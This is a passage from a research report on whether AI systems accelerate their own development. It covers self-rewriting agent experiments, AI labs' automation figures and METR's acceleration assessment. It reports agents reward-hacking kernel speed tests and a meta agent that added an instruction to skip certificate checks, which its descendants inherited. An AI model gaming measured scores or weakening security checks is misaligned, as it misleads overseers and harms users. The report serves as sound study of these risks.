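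His forecast that progress will look more linear than exponential implies different values of r depending on how progress is measured. For algorithmic efficiency to grow linearly with compute fixed and AI doing all the research, β would have to exceed λ by 1. With λ at 0.7, r would then be about 0.41, half the lowest central estimate for any field of software. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, however, each doubling of efficiency adds about the same number of points, so an r of 1 would produce a straight line.

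## Experiments with systems that rewrite themselves

Since 2023, several teams have tested directly whether improvements make later improvements larger, instead of estimating the effect from past human research. They build agents that rewrite parts of themselves, then check what the rewritten agents can do. These experiments are tiny compared with an AI company's research programme, but a team can run one twice from the same starting point and change a single thing between the runs, which no company can do with its past research.

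### What a successor has to show

*From Grind to Grasp*, by Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind, gives a criterion that suits these experiments well. A system must help produce its successor, and the successor must then make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a greater one with the same resources. Sunehag calls this positive recursive gain.

In Sunehag's formal version, each system has to improve on itself. To show that the old system helped, the experimenter also has to alter part of it and see whether this affects how the successor comes about.

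The work needed for an improvement of a given size can't fall forever. If it starts at 1,000 steps and each generation saves at least one step, it can fall at most 999 times. A longer series has to produce larger improvements for the same work. Sunehag uses the term "recursive improvement" only for a chain in which every system shows positive recursive gain over the system that produced it, while the evaluator and the rules for counting work stay the same.

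Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, call for a slightly different comparison. Two runs start from the same system, with the same memory, tasks, permissions and budget. One run uses the old improvement procedure and the other uses the revised one, and neither procedure may change during the run. Any consistent difference between the resulting systems then comes from the revision to the procedure.

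The two tests can give different results. Suppose an agent scores 50 and spends $500 building a successor that scores 60. In a controlled comparison, each agent then gets $500 to improve a fresh copy of the 50-point agent. The original again adds 10 points and the successor adds 14, so the successor is a better improver at equal cost, which is claim (a). The successor then spends $500 improving itself and adds only 8 points, because the easy improvements are gone. This is less than the 10 points the original added, so the successor has not shown positive recursive gain, and claim (b) is false for this pair.

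It also has to be clear what counts as the improvement procedure. Pu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches, and describe three ways to fix it:

- The agent adds an instruction to run the tests first, which changes how it works.
- It changes the rule that selects examples for its training, which changes how it learns.
- It replaces its method for revising such rules, for instance by comparing several candidate rules instead of adjusting one, which changes how it improves.

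They define the process as recursive only if the agent changes its method for revising rules and then uses the new method in later rounds. They also want researchers to report the cost of finding the new method. If a search costing $10,000 finds a procedure that saves $100 per use, the procedure has to run 100 times to recover that cost.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* adds a check on whether the knowledge the improver gained from earlier repairs helps it revise itself. The improver revises itself once with that knowledge and once with the knowledge frozen. If the first revision is better, the knowledge contributed to it.

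*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examines 26 studies that claim to have produced a better improver. Only four compare an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with matched budgets. Three more use identical starting points but don't state that the budgets matched. Another seven compare a whole run in which the improver could change with one in which it couldn't. Comparing whole runs can show that letting the improver change helps, but not that the later improver would beat the earlier one from the same state.

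### Early self-rewriting programs

The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from a short program that asks a language model for better versions of other programs and keeps the best one. The researchers then gave this improver its own code to improve. With GPT-4, the rewritten improvers did better than the original on average, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 they did worse. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* compares a seed improver with its self-improved version in one of its four matched comparisons, and the result was mixed.

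The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) applies self-rewriting to a complete coding agent. The agent writes modified versions of itself, tests them on coding tasks and keeps the successful ones in an archive. Later modifications can start from any agent in the archive, so the search isn't limited to building on the version that currently scores best.

*HYPERAGENTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies the system's main limitation as a hand-written step that analyses past results and generates instructions for what the agent should change. The agent can't edit this step, but it can still get better at improving itself because rewriting its own code is a coding task like the ones it practises on. An agent that writes poetry wouldn't benefit in the same way, since getting better at poems doesn't make it better at editing its code.

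Pu and colleagues report that SICA, another self-rewriting coding agent from 2025, raised its score on 50 software-engineering tasks from 17 per cent to a peak of 53 per cent over 15 rounds of self-editing, at a cost of about $7,000 in model use. The revised agents wrote the later edits, so the loop was recursive in structure. However, the experiment had no control in which the original agent wrote all the edits, so it did not test whether the revised agents were better at making improvements. The original agent might have reached a similar score by itself in 15 attempts.

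### Hyperagents

Zhang and colleagues removed the hand-written step from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Their hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The first version was deliberately simple. Its task agent called a language model once and returned the answer, and its meta agent could use little more than the code, the earlier test results and two tools for editing files and running commands.

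Over many rounds, the meta agents added features such as a persistent memory and a record of how earlier versions had performed. These features change the improvement process, so the researchers measured improvement ability separately from skill at the tasks. For this measure, called improvement@50, they froze a meta agent, let it generate variants of a task agent, and recorded how much better the variants got within 50 rounds. Because the meta agent couldn't change during the test, the result depended on how good an improver it already was.

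In the most informative test, Zhang and colleagues developed hyperagents on two kinds of task, reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots, and then had them build agents for a new field, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The hyperagents still produced better task agents. This could have happened because they brought a better task agent with them, so the researchers tested the two parts separately and found that nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent.

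In other controls, the researchers removed either the self-improvement or the archive, and the system made little or no progress. The full system clearly outperformed earlier self-improving systems at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. On a coding benchmark, its gains were only comparable to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, so letting the system redesign its improver brought no clear advantage where people had already designed a suitable one.

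These results are some of the best evidence for claim (a), but they don't establish that the gains would hold with equal computing or continue over time. Pu and colleagues note that the comparison with a fixed meta agent gave both systems the same number of rounds, and a more elaborate meta agent may use more computing in each round. The simple starting point also left obvious gaps to fill. A system can add a memory only once, and the next improvement to its search may be much harder to find.

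Zhang and colleagues write that their experiments used fixed sets of tasks, fixed evaluation methods and frozen language models, and that the results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. In the main experiments, people also wrote the rule for choosing which agents to modify next.

A change to the meta agent affects all its descendants, whether or not the change is an improvement. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which some of the test tasks used untrustworthy security certificates. The meta agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its descendants inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean set of tests.

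### AIDE² and its seven accepted rewrites

The company Weco AI applied a similar loop to an agent that does AI research. The resulting system, AIDE², has an inner and an outer loop (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*).

In the inner loop, a research agent receives code, a score to improve and a fixed budget in dollars, which must cover both its use of a language model and the cost of running its programs. The agent tries changes until the money runs out, then submits one solution.

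In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The rewritten agent then works on tasks from three areas: training machine-learning models, devising algorithms for contest-style puzzles, and improving the harnesses of other agents. Its grade is its average score on test data that it never sees. If that grade is the highest so far, the outer loop edits this version next. Because the budget is fixed, an agent can't raise its grade by using more resources, and the hidden test data make it harder to succeed by exploiting quirks of the visible score.

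The main run lasted eight days without human help. The outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The same production agent, which people had built, also proposed all 99 rewrites, and none of the discovered agents replaced it during the run. Since the system changed only the agent under development, the seven accepted rewrites show that a fixed improver could keep finding improvements for eight days, but not that the improver got better. It found the first two improvements within six steps and needed 38 steps for the last two. A fixed improver would slow down like this if the remaining improvements were harder to find, although seven acceptances are too few to establish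 a trend.

AIDE² is still more relevant to self-improvement than an ordinary optimisation program, because it improves a research agent. On the same budget, the final agent improves machine-learning code more than the first one did, which is a limited version of claim (a). The gains can compound only if the agent has also become better at rewriting research agents. Harness improvement, one of the three task areas, is close to this skill, but the grade averages it with the other two.

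### What the rewrites changed

The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from one early draft. The final agent chooses among five broad strategies, such as a cautious revision or an aggressive rewrite, and favours those that have worked well while still trying the others. Every five steps it also continues the best solution so far under a different strategy. When a line of work stops producing gains, the agent can therefore change its approach without throwing away a good solution.

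The agent's memory also changed. The original agent included its full history in most requests to the language model, so the requests grew longer as the search went on. The final agent sends a short summary and adds recent error messages only when at least 15 per cent of its programs are failing. This made a typical request on the outside benchmarks between 7 and about 50 times shorter. Shorter requests cost less, which leaves money for more steps.

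Some of the new code did nothing. One accepted change added a rule meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on later runs and found that it had never altered a choice. They say it is unclear which parts of the final agent produce its gains and which are left over from earlier rewrites.

Chance can also affect which rewrites the outer loop keeps. The same agent may search differently each time it runs, so its grade varies. If the outer loop accepts a worse agent because of a lucky grade, later rewrites build on that agent. The agent therefore runs several times on each task and its grade is the average, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

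### Transfer to outside benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues tested two of the discovered agents, from steps 47 and 85, on four benchmarks that had not been used in the selection.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Tasks | Runs per task | Better discovered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Optimisation problems from programming contests | 10 | 10 | Step 85 |
| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning competitions | 22 | 3 | Step 47 |
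| FML-Bench | Machine-learning research code | 18 | 3 | Step 85 |
| WeatherBench 2 | Physics-based weather forecasting | 1 | 3 | Step 47 |

Both agents beat the original on all four benchmarks, and the step-85 agent matched or exceeded Weco's production agent on all of them. The weather result is the most surprising because the selection tasks included nothing like it. Both discovered agents found the same family of changes to the forecasting model in every run, while the original and the production agent each found a comparable solution in at most one run.

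The paper calls this transfer to new tasks "second-order generalization", as distinct from "first-order generalization", which means doing well on the private data of the selection tasks. Second-order generalization is unrelated to the second-order effect, in which a system gets better at producing further improvements. An agent could transfer perfectly to new tasks and still be no better at building its successor.

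The table also shows that later agents aren't always better. Between steps 47 and 85, the outer loop accepted two more rewrites and the grade rose, but the agent did worse on two of the outside benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues expected some such variation because the grade combines very different tasks.

The researchers also checked whether the agents had learned to reward-hack, which means raising a measured score without achieving the real aim. They asked the agents for faster kernels and showed them only the result of an isolated speed test. They then put the kernels into real training programs to see how much of the speedup remained. The original agent reward-hacked in 55 per cent of 38 cases, the step-47 agent in 39 per cent and the final, step-85 agent in 32 per cent. The production agent's rate was also 39 per cent, so the final agent did better than it by only about three cases.

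### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues put a discovered agent in charge of the outer loop to test whether it was also a better improver, which they call the ignition test. Their rule is that a discovered agent should take over the outer loop only if it runs the loop more effectively than the agent that produced it.

They chose the step-47 agent and compared two arms, each with three runs of 50 steps. The step-47 agent proposed the rewrites in one arm, and the production agent did in the other. All six runs started with the step-47 agent as the research agent to improve. Because the arms differed only in which agent proposed the rewrites, this design is close to the controlled comparison that Pu and colleagues recommend.

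The average final grade was 0.780 with the discovered agent in charge and 0.782 with the production agent. On average, the discovered agent's runs reached their final range after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent's. If this difference were real, and each step took the two agents about the same amount of work, the discovered agent would have made a comparable improvement with roughly half the work, which is what positive recursive gain requires. But the runs varied too much for three per arm to show whether the difference was real, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They didn't repeat the test with more runs because of the cost.

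A draw isn't a bad result for the discovered agent, because it descended from a stripped-down program and engineers had worked on its opponent, the production agent, for two years. The researchers saw no obvious loss of performance when the discovered agent took over. But the experiment had no third arm to test the original agent in the same role, so we don't know how much the accepted rewrites added to the agent's skill at improving other agents. They would have added nothing if the original had done just as well, and a lot if it had done much worse, even without a win over the production agent.

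The final grades may also be a poor measure of the difference. Both arms and the main run finished near 0.78, perhaps because the tasks, or the small model that the research agents used, left little room for higher grades. If so, even a much better improver would finish at about the same grade and would only get there faster.

Even a clear win would have established claim (a) for only one generation. Evidence for (b) would require the winner to produce an agent that beat it in the same role, that agent to do the same, and so on, without the gains getting smaller.

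### Changing the harness or changing the model

All these systems rewrote only their harness and left the weights of the underlying language model unchanged. AIDE², for instance, used Gemini 3 Flash for every research agent and Claude Opus 4.7 for the outer loop throughout the run.

A harness can make a model check its work, remember its mistakes or waste less of its budget. It is less clear how far this can extend what the model can do. Pu and colleagues describe experiments in which a smaller model with a better harness beat a larger model when each had one attempt at a problem, but the larger model could win when both had many attempts. This suggests that some harness improvements make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Such gains run out once the model almost always succeeds. Ord's doubt that an agent could take off by rewriting its harness while its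 model stays fixed applies to all these experiments.

Other systems, such as Evo², do retrain a model. Evo² uses the results of earlier changes to a harness to train the model that proposes new ones. Its researchers compared the trained improver with an untrained one, using the same starting harnesses, search method and model for carrying out the tasks. Pu and colleagues count this comparison among the strongest evidence about a revised improver. However, the cost figures exclude training, so the comparison doesn't show that the trained improver is better at equal total cost.

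MASS alternates between searching for better workflows and retraining its model. It went through two cycles, and the retrained model then carried out the tasks, proposed the changes and judged the results. The improvement could have come from any of these roles, so it doesn't show that the system became better at proposing changes.

### MetaRSI

MetaRSI combines both approaches. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, describe three kinds of change that the system can make:

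- It can create new training examples from its own attempts at tasks.
- It can edit its harness, which takes effect immediately but may add text that the model has to process every time it runs.
- It can retrain the model, which costs more at the start but adds nothing to the cost of later use.

Another component decides which change to make next and can rewrite the policy behind each kind of change. A higher-level component revises how it makes these decisions. The same language model fills every role that needs one, so no stronger model supplies the ideas. The system cannot change the final test, the rule for releasing a new version, or the record of resources used. Otherwise, it could raise its score by making the test easier.

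MetaRSI was tested only on programming and science questions with definite answers, which is typical of the field. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 recent self-improving systems and found that 69 per cent relied on something a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. In a separate count of 55 improvement loops, 53 used a check no harder than reproducing a published result. Almost none of the loops were in fields such as history and law, where experts have to judge the work. Even a strong result from MetaRSI would therefore apply to problems that favour self-improvement because their answers are easy to check.

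Pu and colleagues list MetaRSI among six systems whose researchers measured what a revised improver achieved when they used it again. They report that MetaRSI compares improvers given matched starting points and budgets, which is the right design for testing claim (a). The work is a preprint, and no other group is known to have replicated it.

Even if the revised improver won such a comparison, claim (b) would still be open. MetaRSI could be like the imaginary agent that added 14 points where its predecessor had added 10, but could add only 8 to its own score. Testing the claim requires comparing gains from one round to the next at a fixed budget, to see whether the improver gets better as quickly as the remaining improvements get harder.

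## What the AI companies' own figures show

AI companies run the improvement loop on a far larger scale than any experiment with self-rewriting agents, but they never hold the inputs fixed. Each new model comes with more chips, staff and agents. Some of the companies' figures measure how much of the work AI does, others how much more people get done with it, and a few what AI has contributed to training new models. Any of these could rise a long way without making the next improvement larger. If improvements do make later ones larger, models should eventually improve faster than the growth in chips, staff and other inputs can explain.

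### How much of the work AI does

Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

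Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled what the code figure implies for research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions. He points out that if each finding takes a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work, the other work limits total code output, however fast coding becomes. Engineers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their code output. An eightfold rise is well above that limit, so engineers must now be writing more code for each finding.

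Some of the extra code does work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were valuable, but probably worth less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's time, since the company had not chosen to spend that time on them.

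In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI collaborates by doing large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

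According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by grouping about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then analyzed how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, so the ratings depend on how well Claude judges its own role.

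Even if the ratings are accurate, the share of tasks that Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster staff work. If those tasks used to take 26 per cent of staff time, and every task is necessary, then handing them over completely lets the same people do at most 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as much work. The real gain could be smaller, because people still supervise Claude, or larger, because Claude also speeds up tasks that it doesn't lead.

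In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running models that write code for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. Cunningham and colleagues take the increase as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research, since a company wouldn't divert so much compute without getting something in return. But the figure measures an input, and OpenAI could use 100 times as much compute on agents even if their extra work adds less and less.

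### How much more people get done

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises the output of a person or team. The best way to measure it is to assign AI use at random. Joel Becker and three colleagues at METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from projects the developers knew well. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

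The slowdown is out of date because the trial used models that predate the current coding agents. The gap between what happened and what people believed still matters, because nearly every later figure relies on people's own estimates. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers who answered a 2026 METR survey estimated their gains at 1.4-fold to twofold.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of project they would have been working on anyway. Anthropic expects the true increase was somewhat lower, partly because METR has shown that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

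METR (2026) was harsher about an earlier Anthropic staff survey, used in the company's February risk report. METR's reviewers thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, the framing and coarseness of its questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the research organisation Redwood Research, gives a low-confidence guess that AI made Anthropic's staff effectively about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. It also suggests that well-informed employees who have considered the question in detail would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

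Part of the gap may arise because people estimating their own productivity can easily leave out delays that lower the whole organisation's output. Someone who finishes a coding task in a quarter of the time may still wait just as long for an experiment to run. Anthropic has also found that as staff produce more code, human review becomes the new bottleneck.

Uplift also applies only to labour, and research needs chips as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If labour has a weight of a third in research effort, a fourfold uplift multiplies that effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

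### What AI has added to training

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses the company's Gemini models to propose programs, tests them automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. This made the multiplication 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

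This is a real case of an AI system making its successors faster to train, but the gain is first-order and small. The two percentages imply that the kernel took only about 5 per cent of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved.

Anthropic gives every new model the same test, which is to speed up a program that trains a small AI model as much as it can without breaking the program's results. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

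Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speed-up in real training, since it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The comparison between models is more useful because they all start from the same code, and the later ones are clearly better at improving it. This is close to claim (a), that an improved system is a better improver at equal cost, although the models' running costs weren't matched. But the shared starting point also means that the problem doesn't get harder from one model to the next. Real training code already contains the savings that earlier models and engineers found, and claim (b) depends on how much a new model can add to those.

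In another experiment from April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents reached 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, where it achieved much less.

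Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It took 129 points in real work sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session turned out, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher did. It rated the suggestion better 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview.

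These were moments when people had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is evidence that the models' judgement is improving, but they were still far from replacing the researchers' judgement in general. Results in system cards, the documents the companies publish about new models, are also uneven. Cunningham and colleagues note that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but have low pass rates on complex debugging.

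### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues use figures like these to argue that the feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration. They multiply the strengths of three links, and the product has to exceed 1 for the acceleration to continue.

1. **From research effort to efficiency.** This is the return to research, r, which they put at about 1.
2. **From efficiency to capability.** Epoch AI's data on models and their training compute give an elasticity of about 6.5. In practice, each 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
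3. **From capability to research effort.** Hardly any data exist for this link, so they work out how strong it would have to be. The answer is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which gives their threshold of about 15 per cent more effort per ECI point.

For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. At the threshold, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive. AlphaEvolve's saving of 1 per cent would be worth about 0.065 points, and that 0.065-point gain would have to raise research effort by 1 per cent to reproduce itself.

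Their figure of about 9 per cent per point so far comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points less. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside Claude Code in February 2025. They treat the uplift in early 2025 as roughly zero, because estimates from that time were not conclusively above zero. They then spread the fourfold figure from Anthropic's poll evenly over the 16 points.

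The shortfall looks larger when measured over the whole period. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so 16 points take about 3.6 doublings. If r is 1, research effort also has to double about 3.6 times, a nearly twelvefold rise, while a fourfold uplift is only two doublings.

### How easily the answer changes

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is probably the least certain input. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year, a 2024 estimate for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Estimates for the whole process of making a model are higher. The table applies the paper's formula to four published growth rates, keeping the assumption that research effort triples every year. The uplifts in the last column were calculated for this report and do not appear in the paper.

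| Efficiency growth per year | What the estimate covers | Return to research (r) | Rise in effort needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at the largest scale | 0.83 | 19-fold |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1 | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | The whole process (2025 estimate) | 1.14 | 9-fold |
| 10-fold | The whole process (2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 3.2-fold |

The verdict flips when efficiency grows about sevenfold a year, so at tenfold a fourfold rise in effort is more than enough.

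The last row is doubtful because it combines a newer estimate of efficiency growth with an older figure for growth in research effort, which may have sped up too. The 100-fold rise at OpenAI suggests that effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. They keep the lower figure because inference was probably still a small part of research spending, and because their own estimate of efficiency growth also dates from before the rise. The second reason doesn't apply to the newer estimate, which calls for newer figures for effort. If efficiency and effort both grow tenfold a year, r is 1 again and the threshold is back at 15 per cent.

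The fourfold uplift is also very likely an overestimate, and it covers only labour. If labour has a weight of a third, total effort rises by a factor of 1.6, and no row of the table comes close to the threshold, because reaching it would require a return to research above 5. Redwood Research's figure of 1.55 gives almost the same result even if only labour counts.

A second way to estimate how much one ECI point raises research effort does not rely on surveys. Cunningham and colleagues use older estimates of how well extra inference compute can make up for a weaker model. These imply that one ECI point is equivalent to having roughly 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers. If companies spend their money efficiently, 1 per cent more AI labour raises research effort by 1 per cent multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to inference. If that share is a third, a point would raise effort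 by 5 to 10 per cent. For a point to raise effort by 15 per cent, the share would have to be half if a point is equivalent to 30 per cent more workers, and all of research spending if it is equivalent to 15 per cent more. No company publishes this share. The estimates date from 2023 and combine two studies with different tasks and models, so they provide only a rough check.

The calculation could be too pessimistic, mainly because it uses an average. The threshold applies to the next point, and later points may be worth more than earlier ones. Suppose the first 10 of the 16 points raised research effort to 1.5 times its starting level, and the last 6 raised it from there to 4 times. Each of the first 10 would then be worth about 4 per cent, and each of the last 6 about 18 per cent. The average would still be 9 per cent, but the feedback would already have crossed the threshold.

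Cunningham and colleagues think the link is getting stronger. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note on the paper for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

### Whether models are improving faster

If AI were speeding up AI research a good deal, models should be improving faster. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI dates a faster trend in the ECI to early 2024. AI assistance is an unlikely cause, because the change came a year before Claude Code, when there was little sign that AI made engineers more productive. Evidently, capabilities can start to grow faster for other reasons.

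Todd concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. He warned that a recent jump in performance was a single data point, and that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it.

More recent evidence from inside Anthropic points to a real change in the pace of AI R&D. METR investigated the company between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its researchers examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

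Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years' worth of progress in one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central estimate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

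The result depends heavily on whether unreleased models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi observes that with public models alone, one could argue that capability jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. A single jump would fit the apple-picking model, in which a more capable AI finds a batch of improvements that its predecessor couldn't reach. With the internal models included, the rate itself is higher. Anthropic's estimates rose over the same months, from at least 1.5 times the old pace in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model.

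METR's estimate is still uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. That drop might be partly because the acceleration is specific to Anthropic, and partly because the analysis compares Anthropic's internal models with other companies' public ones.

Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Both warnings are consistent with AI research speeding up first on narrow, checkable work.

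Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". OpenAI gives no comparable number, but its *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly describes the most capable systems as already driving research progress inside leading companies.

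On the same day as its assessment, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Twice the pace, with growing inputs

A doubling of pace is strong evidence that AI now contributes a lot to AI research. It doesn't show whether the feedback could sustain itself, but METR's figures allow a rough calculation of that, though the calculation is not METR's own.

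If better software and growing training compute each accounted for half of the rise in scores before October 2025, as Davidson assumes in his speed-up calculator, each contributed 0.5 to an old pace of 1. The pace is now 1.9. Compute still contributes 0.5, because its growth has not sped up, so software must now contribute 1.4, or 2.8 times as much as before. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase of 0.9, software would have contributed about 0.7 without it. In that case, AI makes software progress about twice as fast. Allowing for duplicated effort, with λ at 0.7, that speed-up takes about 2.8 times as much research effort.

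Anthropic's employees report a far larger effect on their own work. In informal Slack polls, those using its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The two results may be compatible. If labour has a weight of a third in research effort, a 12-fold uplift multiplies total effort by 12^(1/3), or about 2.3, which is within the range of 2 to 2.8 implied by the change of pace.

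A 2- to 2.8-fold rise in research effort is still not enough on average by the standard of Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic's newest models should score at least 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and for a 16-point gain the standard requires research effort to rise 12-fold if r is 1, or 3.2-fold if r is 2.1. The top of the 2- to 2.8-fold range falls just short of the second requirement.

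The newest steps may be stronger than the average, since METR thinks that AI's contribution has been growing. With r at 1, the threshold is a doubling of research effort for every 4.5 ECI points. In the two Slack results, reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. That step exceeded the threshold if the newest model scores less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5 and productivity translates fully into research effort. If labour has a weight of a third, the doubling raises effort by only 26 per cent, and the gap would have to be less than 1.5 points.

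Self-sustaining acceleration also requires the pace to keep rising while compute and staff stay fixed, but neither stayed fixed at Anthropic. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at once on the company's most-used internal platform. METR's finding about compute concerns training runs, whereas these agents use inference compute. The 80 per cent that METR attributes to AI may therefore combine the effects of better models and of more copies of them. Only the effect of better models would continue if the supply of chips stopped growing.

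Suppose agents do ten times as much useful work as before, because the company runs five times as many of them and each does twice as much. Even with a fixed number of chips, the company could have run more agents by moving chips from other uses, as OpenAI appears to have done on a large scale. But it can do that only until it can spare no more chips from experiments and training. After that, further growth in AI labour has to come from models that do more with each chip, and the theory of an intelligence explosion depends on this part of the feedback.

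METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. METR says most of the speed-up so far has come from people using models as research assistants, but it sees some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

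## Why the effect is hard to demonstrate, and which tests would show it

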